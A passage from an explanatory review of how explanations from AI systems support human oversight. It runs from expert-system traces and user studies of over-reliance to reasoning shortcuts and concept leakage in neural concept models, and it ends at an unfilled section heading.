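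Barzilay and colleagues objected instead that Rex had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. In their own program, which advised software engineers on security, the expert system filled in a separate, simpler model for explanation while it reasoned. This tied the explanation to the run but left out some detail. For the reasoning, the relation "prevents" connected a defence with its location, the damage it prevented, where it prevented that damage, and the kinds of damage that could defeat it. The model for explanation kept only the defence and the damage it prevented. A user could read that a defence prevented an attack without learning from that statement what would make the defence fail.

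### Why commercial tools kept simple traces

Most companies built expert systems with "shells", general-purpose packages to which they added their own rules. Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial shells offered MYCIN-style explanations based on traces. To explain the rules themselves, most shells displayed fixed text that a developer had attached to each rule or variable. Swartout had criticised this method because the text and the code could become inconsistent.

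Southwick attributes the limits of these shells partly to their generality. A shell can log the rules it applies in any subject, from medicine to tax, but it cannot supply the causes behind them. The shells also gave developers no built-in way to record those causes. KEE, a leading product from IntelliCorp, added sophisticated graphics to display its rules and inferences, but its explanations were still basic answers to HOW and WHY questions.

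There was also little pressure to do more. Barzilay and colleagues found that a popular 1994 textbook on expert systems stressed the importance of explanation twice in its introduction and did not mention it again in the remaining 600 pages.

Traces did have an advantage, however. Wick reports that specialists at a 1993 workshop considered the system's actual method especially useful for answering "what if" and "why not" questions. Tong's program, which translated English into Malay, stored a snapshot after every step, so a user could return to a snapshot, change a value and rerun the translation from there. This intervention works because the record describes the real computation, and it would not be possible with a reconstructed explanation.

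### The five questions applied to XPLAIN and reconstructive explanation

1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* XPLAIN defined its terms by their place in the causal model, but users could still misread them. In the 1979 trials, the Advisor asked whether a patient's renal (kidney) function was stable. The user hesitated because it was abnormal but not changing. Swartout had to explain that this counted as stable, and XPLAIN did nothing to resolve such confusion. EES could at least describe its terms when a user asked.

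2. *Does the answer depend on them?* In the parts that the Writer generated, the program's behaviour depended on the recorded facts and principles. Developers could also write parts by hand, and XPLAIN could only translate those into English, as older systems did. With reconstructive explanation, the expert system has already reached its answer before the explainer starts, so editing the explanation changes nothing.

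3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* XPLAIN could not explain the checks that the Writer made before combining two dose reductions. Swartout had regarded them as technical matters, but later recognised that doctors might well want to know whether two effects add up. XPLAIN also hid record-keeping steps from doctors on purpose, though a maintainer could display them again. A reconstructed explanation can omit a step that decided the answer and include one that played no part.

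4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* XPLAIN's replies were short and in medical terms, but Wick thought the information best suited to engineers. They could correct a fact in the domain model and run the Writer again, whereas a doctor could not do so during a consultation. Nor could XPLAIN indicate how much a recommendation mattered. Swartout gives the example of advice at 11 p.m. to wait three hours before the next dose. The doctor would have to wake the patient at two in the morning, although a few hours make little difference with digitalis.

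5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* The dose of 0.20 follows from the recorded steps. But Swartout rebuilt only the parts of the Advisor that anticipated and assessed toxicity. He had not yet rebuilt the parts that judged whether the drug was working, modelled its excretion and made the resulting adjustments to the dose, so XPLAIN could not justify a complete course of treatment. A reconstructed explanation can lead logically to the right conclusion even when the expert system reached it by a bad argument.

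## Whether explanations helped the people who used them

The developers of MYCIN and XPLAIN assumed that users wanted explanations and would make better decisions with them. Early evidence that users wanted them came from *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were on the medical school's faculty or practised nearby.

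The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer adviser from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions ranked first, at 1.42, ahead of being available at any time and place (1.14). Never making an error in planning treatment (−0.25) and never making an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom. Physicians were apparently willing to work with a fallible program if it explained itself. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate.

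The survey measured what physicians said they wanted. Nearly half had no experience with computers, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would have used an explanation during a consultation. Teach and Shortliffe also advised developers to make explanations "understandable and persuasive", two qualities that can conflict when the advice is wrong.

### Acceptance, understanding and error detection

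Wallis and Shortliffe list four purposes of explanation in a medical adviser: helping developers find errors while they build the system, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them what they don't know. The second and third are meant to win the user's agreement, while finding errors is listed as a task for developers.

Studies of explanations have measured three different outcomes, which the pneumonia example can illustrate:

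- **Acceptance:** the doctor prescribes the amoxicillin.
- **Understanding:** the doctor knows what the recommendation was based on, and could predict what the system would recommend for a patient with an allergy.
- **Error detection:** the doctor notices when the recommendation is wrong.

Oversight requires detecting errors, and understanding an AI system's reasoning is valuable partly because it should help people do that. Accepting the system's advice is good only when the advice is correct. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Rejecting correct advice is also a mistake, since a doctor who rejected every recommendation would never miss an error but would get no benefit from the system. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution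 Plans* (2026), people checked an AI's plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained errors. The experimenters counted rejecting a sound draft as under-reliance.

To separate these outcomes, an experimenter has to include wrong advice and record two numbers: *r*, the share of right advice that people accept, and *w*, the share of wrong advice that they accept. Error detection is then 1 − *w*, and the gap *r* − *w* indicates how well people tell right advice from wrong. If the system is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the share of good decisions is:

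*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose an explanation makes people agree with the system more often, raising both *r* and *w* by ten percentage points. If the system is right 75% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises by five points, even though people miss more of the system's errors. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation had worked.

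*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Between the first interface and the fourth, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Because most of the advice was right, accepting more of it raised the share of good decisions from about 62% to 67%. The gap between the two acceptance rates barely changed, and the paper concludes that richer interfaces did not help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect.

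### What changed auditors' minds

The best-known experiment on the older kinds of explanation measured acceptance. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared traces, justifications and explanations of strategy. Their subjects were 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the output of a simulated expert system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes the procedure:

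1. The auditors read the system's conclusions about a hypothetical medical products company. The experimenters had written these themselves.
2. They rated how strongly they believed each of six conclusions.
3. They chose one of the three kinds of explanation to read.
4. They rated their belief again.

Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs the most. This fits Clancey's experience with the tetracycline rule, where students could see the rule but wanted to know the reason for it. But according to the review, the auditors preferred traces as well as justifications to explanations of strategy, and spent more time reading them.

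Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions require judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Oversight matters most in those fields, but a rise in belief is also hardest to interpret there. An auditor who believes a conclusion more strongly after reading a good reason for it may have learned something or may have been persuaded of something false, and the ratings are the same either way.

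This is a practical concern for auditors, whose job is to doubt what a company tells them. The review also describes a 1995 study in which Swinney gave 41 auditors printouts from an expert system that judged whether a company had set aside enough money against bad loans. Swinney was concerned that a favourable evaluation would make auditors less sceptical and the audit less effective. A change of mind that could count as a success in Ye and Johnson's experiment could therefore be a danger in Swinney's.

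### When people ask for an explanation

Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the research in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and concluded that explanations matter to users when something in the output looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to continue with the problem. People tend not to use explanations that take too much effort to get, so Gregor and Benbasat recommend displaying them automatically where this isn't intrusive, or putting them behind a link, and fitting them to the case at hand.

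They found that well-designed explanations can improve performance, learning and users' opinion of the system. They also expected explanations that adequately justify the knowledge they offer to be more persuasive and to produce more trust and agreement, a prediction that again concerns acceptance.

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, had earlier tried to explain why people rarely ask computers to explain themselves. Explanations are common in conversations between people but scarce in records of people using computers, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. The poor quality of computers' explanations therefore cannot be the whole reason. Gilbert suggests that people may not expect a computer to explain itself well, and that the unfamiliar situation may lead them to give commands instead of asking questions.

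Gilbert also writes that users usually try to make sense of a system's output on their own first, and ask the system for an explanation only if they fail or doubt the answer they reach.

This habit saves time but is a poor safeguard against plausible errors. Amoxicillin is an ordinary treatment for a patient with fever, cough and a suspicious X-ray. A doctor can explain that recommendation without help, so they have no reason to type WHY and will not discover that the network was responding to a scanner mark. People are most likely to read the steps when the advice surprises them, but they would have questioned that advice anyway.

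*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar weakness in an experiment where 36 programmers supervised a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. Some of the agent's results were correct, some failed visibly, and others had silent defects, meaning they looked fine but were wrong. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not expose the problem, and sometimes they misread evidence of a defect.

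### Reading a language model's reasoning

Language models now show their reasoning without being asked. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing that reasoning helps people judge answers they cannot check themselves.

Participants who had finished high school each saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. The language model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

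Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of it. The last two groups read explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One group's explanations argued for the answer, and the other's gave arguments on both sides.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
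|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In their data, however, the reasoning text also helped people do this. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong answers, and its readers judged as accurately overall as the group that read both sides. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

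The reasoning text still did not help people detect errors. People who saw every step accepted more than half of the wrong answers, as did people who saw no steps. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 47%, but each percentage in the table's middle columns comes from only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for flaws that the experimenters had put into a model's reasoning. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed more and trusted more also found fewer errors. A likely reason why people miss errors in reasoning they have read is that they read it less critically when they like the conclusion.

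Omissions were the hardest errors to find. This is a problem for any symbolic record, because readers can inspect the steps it contains but must already know a good deal to notice that one is missing. For example, the Digitalis Advisor did not change its excretion estimate when handling myxedema.

### Feeling informed

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful, the highest share for any type of explanation, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning texts. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer. R1's own reasoning text may not be a faithful record either, but R1 produced it before answering.

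When people found a reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. Most of the answers with unhelpful texts were wrong, so a muddled text may be a useful warning that a fluent explanation written afterwards would hide.

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026), 15 researchers in computing or health care read reasoning texts on medical calculations and rated how clear the steps were and how confident they felt of having understood them. Pal and colleagues also gave the texts to other language models and measured how often those models agreed with one another and how often they were correct. The ratings followed agreement more closely than correctness, and the models could agree on a wrong answer. This pattern is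 tentative because the texts came from only four sources. The raters also did not have to use the texts for anything, so their ratings measure a feeling of understanding.

To measure understanding itself, an experimenter has to compare what users believe about the system with how it works. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes one such study, by Tullio and colleagues (2007), in an office where displays outside managers' doors showed estimates of whether the managers could be interrupted. A statistical model produced the estimates. One group of workers saw only the estimate, while the other also saw the sensor data behind it, such as whether the manager was typing. After six weeks, some workers still believed that the managers controlled the displays or that the system followed simple rules. Only three participants had come to believe that it used a statistical model.

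### When explanations did help people find errors

The clearest success comes from an experiment on how explanations are laid out. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to grade-school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused unit. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

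Some students read the solution as ordinary text. The others used one of three interactive versions, which presented the same content as text in separate steps, lines of simplified computer code, or a graph whose nodes held the quantities and whose links showed the operations. The interactive versions also displayed a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour. Students found the wrong step in 66% of cases with plain text, 79% with separate steps, 80% with code and 85% with the graph. Those using the interactive versions were no slower than those reading plain text.

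The figure to rely on here is how often students found the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues also report how often students correctly judged a whole solution right or wrong, which rose from 73.5% with plain text to 85.6% with the graph. But a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Each student saw only one correct solution, so they had little opportunity to mark a correct solution wrong, and we can't learn much about under-reliance from the experiment.

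The study also does not show that graphs are better than other structured formats. The three interactive versions did not differ significantly, and the colours or the summary may account for much of the benefit. The students seem to have benefited from being able to compare each step with the facts of the problem more easily than in a block of text. The task also favoured them more than ordinary use would, because they knew the mathematics and had been told to look for errors, and nearly every solution had one.

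The errors were also in the displayed steps, where a careful reader could find them. If a network had mislabeled a scanner mark as "consolidation", a graph of the pneumonia reasoning would have looked just as tidy, and the doctor could not have found the error by reading it.

Another approach is to hide the system's answer from the user. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the answers improved their accuracy only on questions the model had got right. Other participants answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, and their results did not show this lopsided pattern. For the pneumonia patient, this would mean asking the doctor whether the X-ray shows consolidation before revealing the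 system's answer, so that the doctor's judgement is a separate piece of evidence.

How much the reader already knows probably also matters. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation, 62% with the reasoning text and 64% with arguments on both sides. People who knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation or a short summary. These subgroups were small, but the pattern is plausible, because an explanation should help most when the reader can follow the argument and hasn't already solved the problem.

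### Why rule traces failed users

Several of these findings fit what happened with MYCIN. Its users had to ask for an explanation and then request further rules one at a time, and Gregor and Benbasat found that people avoid this kind of effort. MYCIN's users would mostly have asked when a question or conclusion surprised them. If they wanted reasons, the trace contained none, and Ye and Johnson's auditors found reasons more convincing than steps.

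Gilbert adds that a trace covers only one case. To predict from it what the program would do with another patient, the reader has to know which facts the conclusion depended on. A developer who knows the rules can work this out, so traces were good for debugging. A doctor who saw only rule 037 applied to one bacterium would find it much harder.

This explains why people seldom used traces and found them unsatisfying. None of the older studies measured how well traces exposed wrong advice, so we can't conclude that they did it badly. Ye and Johnson found that justifications increased belief more than traces did, but this doesn't show whether justifications were better or worse at revealing mistakes.

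The recent experiments do measure error detection, but in students checking language models rather than doctors checking rule-based systems. The reasoning texts they used may not describe how the model reached its answer, whereas MYCIN's traces described what the program had done. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that much oversight research consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A doctor with patients waiting has less time than a student in a classroom, and much more to lose by missing an error.

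A direct test would combine the two kinds of study. Doctors would receive advice that was sometimes wrong, with a trace, a justification or no explanation, and the experimenters would count how many errors the doctors caught. The source of the error would probably matter. A trace might help most when the program had started from a false observation, such as a mistaken gram stain, because the doctor could spot the mistake in the list of established facts. When the rule itself didn't suit the patient, as in Clancey's tetracycline example, the doctor would need the justification.

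## Networks that predict named concepts: wrong meanings and hidden information

Doctors entered MYCIN's observations themselves, so a gram stain in the trace meant what the doctor had meant by it. In later systems, a neural network supplies the observations. The network turns an image into named concepts, such as "red light: yes", and fixed rules or a simple learned formula turn the concepts into an answer.

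Two faults can arise in the concepts a network predicts between the image and the answer. In a reasoning shortcut, the network attaches a name to the wrong thing, such as using "red light" to mean "pedestrian". Leakage occurs when the name is right but the number the network predicts for that concept also carries other information. Neither fault necessarily makes the answers less accurate, so ordinary testing can miss both.

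### Learning concepts from the answers alone

Researchers call the task of linking a symbol to the things it stands for the symbol grounding problem. In ordinary programming, the programmer solves it by choosing a name and using it consistently. A neural network has to learn the link from data, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain why it can learn the wrong one. (A language model that translates a question into logic can also give a symbol the wrong meaning.)

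Their running example is a car that decides from a dashcam image whether to stop. The rule is:

stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is present

People have labelled each training image "stop" or "go", but nobody has recorded whether it shows a red light or a pedestrian, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. In a common design, training then works as follows:

1. The network looks at an image and gives each concept a probability, say 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian.
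2. The program applies the rule to these probabilities. If it treats the concepts as independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92.
3. The program compares this with the correct decision and adjusts the network to make that decision more probable.

Step 3 does not depend on which concept produced the decision. If an image shows a pedestrian and the label is "stop", the network can improve its score by raising the probability of either a pedestrian or a red light.

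The same ambiguity occurs in arithmetic. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the digits correctly, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would leave only the correct reading. Marra and colleagues describe a task with even less guidance, in which the network sees three digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third, so it can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0.

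### Counting the shortcuts in the traffic example

Extra examples helped with the digits but cannot help with the car, because the rule leaves red lights and pedestrians interchangeable even if the training images cover every combination of the two.

There are four true situations. A map, written α, assigns to each true situation *g* the concepts that the network reports in it. If β is the rule that turns concepts into a decision, a reasoning shortcut is a map that misreports at least one situation but leaves every decision correct:

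β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every situation *g* in the training data

Here are the intended map and two shortcuts:

| What is really there | Intended report | Shortcut: every hazard is a red light | Shortcut: names swapped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light | Stop |
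| Both | Both | Red light | Both | Stop |

To count all such maps, take the situations one at a time. When neither hazard is present, the car should go, and only the report "neither" leads to that decision. Each of the three stop situations can take any of the three reports that lead to stopping. The number of maps that preserve every decision is therefore:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

One of these is the intended map, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The count covers only deterministic maps, in which the network always gives the same report for the same situation. A network can also divide its probability among several of these maps and still make the right decisions.

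The number grows quickly. Marconato and colleagues show that if *M* different reports lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies it by *M* to the power *M*. Adding a stop sign as a third reason to stop gives eight situations, seven of which lead to stopping, so stopping contributes a factor of 7⁷, or 823,543.

Testing only the car's decisions would reveal no errors under any of these maps. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real-world use, but researchers have found them after standard training on many benchmarks, including one built from dashcam images.

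### Reusing the concepts in an ambulance

If the car only has to follow its original rule, a shortcut does not harm its driving, but its explanations are still wrong. For example, it may report that it stopped for a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian.

The driving goes wrong when engineers reuse the network under a different rule. For example, an ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network reports every hazard as a red light, an ambulance using it will not stop for a pedestrian during an emergency. The new rule is correct and the program applies it correctly, so reading the rule would not reveal the problem.

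Of the 27 maps, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight would only make it stop unnecessarily at a red light, and four would always lead to the right decision.

A shortcut can also make an accurate correction dangerous, even in the original car. Suppose a passenger sees a pedestrian ahead while the display reads "red light: yes, pedestrian: no". There is no red light, so the passenger corrects that entry. The rule then no longer stops the car, and it drives at the pedestrian. To prevent this, the passenger would have had to correct both concepts.

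Formal verification has the same weakness. Engineers might prove that the car always stops when its network classifies something as a pedestrian, but the proof would not cover pedestrians that the network classifies as something else.

### Why it is hard to rule out shortcuts

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training by checking whether the rules permit more than one map. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Their result concerns one-to-one maps, in which different things always receive different names.

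A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether the task is free of shortcuts, and a single alternative map that satisfies the rules proves that it is not. Proving that it is requires ruling out every alternative, and there may be an enormous number of them. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. A method that was fast on every task could therefore be used to solve all those problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

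In their proof, Takemura and colleagues convert a logical formula into a learning task in which each shortcut corresponds to one way of making the formula true. The task has no shortcuts exactly when nothing can make the formula true, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

This result covers the worst case, and small tasks can still be manageable. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for every alternative map and, if it finds any, adds requirements until only the intended map remains. Marconato and colleagues describe another tool, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts when an exact count would take too long.

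Simple checks, such as testing whether swapping any two names breaks a rule, are not a safe substitute. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three symbols that should read 0, 1 and 2. The rules require each symbol to be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but the wrong readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy the rules.

A few labels can sometimes rule out every wrong reading. In another of their examples, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the network is told only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight readings that give each image a different digit fit these sums. If a person identifies the first image, two readings remain, and identifying the second leaves one. In less favourable cases, the person has to label every image on which the possible readings disagree.

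### Remedies for shortcuts and what they cost

The traffic example is small enough to show how much each remedy achieves:

| Change to the training | Maps left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | None |
| Label the concepts in one stop situation | 9 | People must annotate images |
| Label the concepts in two stop situations | 3 | More annotation |
| Require different reports for different situations | 6 | An extra network and more computing |
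| Train on the ambulance rule as well | 4 | Examples of correct decisions in emergencies |
| Predict each concept from its own input | 1 | Something must first find the light and the road in each image |

Labelling fixes part of the map. If people label the concepts in images that show only a pedestrian, the network has to report that situation correctly. The other two stop situations keep three options each, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 maps. Labelling all three would leave only the intended map. A complete guarantee may require labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added concept. Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models can misidentify even basic visual concepts.

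Separate inputs remove all the shortcuts without any concept labels. Suppose engineers crop each image so that one network sees only the traffic light and another sees only the road:

1. When neither hazard is present, the car should go, so both networks have to report "no".
2. When only the light is red, the road network sees the same empty road as before and again reports "no". The car should stop, so the light network has to report "yes".
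3. When there is only a pedestrian, the light network reports "no" as it did in step 1, so the road network has to report "yes".

This determines what each network must output for every input. In practice, another program usually has to locate the light and the road, and its mistakes enter the training data.

One way to require a different report for each situation is to add a network that must redraw the original image from the concepts. It cannot do this if "red light" stands for two different scenes. Six of the 27 maps give every situation its own report, but the swapped map is one of them, so this requirement does not rule it out. Redrawing is also much harder for a street scene than for a handwritten digit.

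Engineers can sometimes add a rule instead. Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is green, a network that correctly predicts "green light" can then no longer label the pedestrian as a red light. Engineers can't do the same with the rules of addition, because changing them would change the task.

Remedies for shortcuts have worked less well outside small examples. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels removed all shortcuts from tasks with digits and simple shapes. Researchers had evaluated four of the ten listed remedies on the dashcam benchmark, including concept labels, and none of the four removed every shortcut.

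If some shortcuts remain, a system can at least warn its users about them. One method, called bears, trains five to ten networks and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. One network may label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. All the networks make the same decisions and label green lights the same way, so averaging their predictions gives high confidence in "green light" and low confidence in the two confused concepts. Standard networks tend to give high confidence for all three.

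Making one network less certain does not work as well. If the network treats the concepts as independent and gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% probability that neither is present, so the car would have a 25% probability of going when it should stop.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, normally rely on concept labels. One network, the concept encoder, turns an image into a list of concept values. A predictor, often just a weighted sum, turns the list into an answer:

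image → concept values → answer

Researchers often test these models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its labels cover 312 attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on both the attributes and the species. The predictor learns how much weight to give each attribute instead of following rules written by people.

These models also let a user correct a concept and see the answer change. If the model gets a wing's colour wrong, a birdwatcher can enter the right colour, and the predictor recalculates the species. If engineers rebuilt the pneumonia system in this form, the doctor could change "consolidation" from "yes" to "no" and get a new recommendation.

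Marconato and colleagues point out that, even with concept labels, a system that learns its rules as well as its concepts can identify the concepts accurately and still learn the wrong rules.

### How a concept's value carries extra information

A concept's label is only yes or no, but its value in these models is usually a number, which can carry extra information. Suppose the rebuilt pneumonia model gives "consolidation" a value of 0.84 on most X-rays that show it, and 0.91 when the image also has the mark of a portable scanner. Both values count as "yes" and match the label. The mark tends to appear on X-rays of very sick patients, so the predictor can learn to recommend stronger treatment at 0.91. The doctor reads "consolidation: yes", which is true, and cannot see that the scanner has affected the recommendation.

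*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each value to contain all the information the label gives about its concept but does not limit what else the value may contain. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms of leakage in terms of mutual information. This quantity, written *I*(*A*; *B*), measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ the model's value for it and *Y* the correct answer:

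- **Task leakage:** *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*). The model's value reveals more about the answer than the true concept does, as in the scanner example.
- **Inter-concept leakage:** *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ). The value for one concept reveals more about another concept than the true concept does. For instance, the value for wing colour might also encode the shape of the beak.

Some models also have a side channel, a set of unnamed values that pass from the image to the predictor alongside the named concepts. Designers add it to supply information that the concepts lack.

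### What leakage does to a correction

When a doctor changes "consolidation" from "no" to "yes", the program has to represent "yes" as a number. On the model's internal scale, complete certainty corresponds to infinity, which the predictor cannot use. Almudévar and colleagues explain that programs therefore usually insert the 95th percentile of the values from the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

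This works well if the value means only "consolidation". If it also carries other information, the correction replaces that information too. In the scanner example, the highest values came from portable scans, so the number for "yes" might be close to 0.91. A doctor who meant to correct one fact about the lung would then also unknowingly mark the scan as coming from a portable scanner.

The predictor's response is therefore hard to foresee, and a true correction could make the recommendation worse.

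### The case for some leakage

Almudévar and colleagues want each value to contain nothing beyond its concept. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is impractical when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles will struggle if the list omits "scales". The missing information is in the image, but a predictor that receives only pure concepts cannot use it.

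He tested this on a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified the species in 47.61% of images. A model with the same concepts plus a side channel of 500 unnamed values identified it in 73.31%, and predicted the concepts almost as accurately as the first model.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the extra values contain all the information about the answer that is in the image but missing from the concepts.
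- **Localisation:** what a concept contributes to the answer stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept.

To encourage this, he adds a penalty during training. The program sets every concept to its true value, leaves the extra values unchanged, and penalises the model if its answer is still wrong. This pushes the model towards using the named concepts where they help and the side channel for everything else. In one type of model, the penalty added about 10% to the training time.

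With the penalty, models with large side channels responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted concepts for each species. On average, the leaky model trained with the penalty shared 4.31 of its top five with the model without leakage. Two separately trained models without leakage shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without the penalty shared only 2.01. He concludes that a well-trained leaky model uses concepts much as a model that people accept as interpretable does.

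This is good evidence that the named concepts keep their roles. It is weaker evidence about the 500 unnamed values, which together could outweigh the top five concepts on any particular image. The leaky model's advantage of almost 26 points must come largely from information that the named concepts do not record. This may not matter for identifying birds, but it might in medicine, where some of that information could concern the scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address it.

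### Corrections that make the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's training penalty addresses the case where a user has corrected every concept, but real users will correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some concepts have been corrected and others have not, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the paper partly revises his own earlier position.

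They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts *S* as the change in the model's average error:

harm(*S*) = error after correcting *S* − error before any correction

A positive number means that correcting concepts to their true values made the model worse. Verghese and colleagues proved that this can happen even when leakage appears benign. They constructed cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

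This happens because the predictor learns to use the concepts and the extra values together, and to compensate for the concepts' typical mistakes. Suppose the pneumonia model often misses consolidation on portable scans, and its side channel records the type of scanner. The predictor may learn that "no consolidation" on a portable scan often means pneumonia. When the doctor corrects the concept to "yes", the side channel still indicates a portable scan. That combination was rare in training, so the predictor's answer may be poor.

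To measure how often corrections do harm in practice, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model was at some point worse than before any correction.

They then added a second penalty, applied during training whenever another true correction increases the error. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy in naming the species stayed at about 78% in all versions.

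These increases are small averages over many images, so a single correction probably would not change the answer in most cases. The result is still worrying for oversight because every correction in the experiment was correct, whereas a busy doctor will sometimes enter a wrong one.

### Remedies for leakage and what they cost

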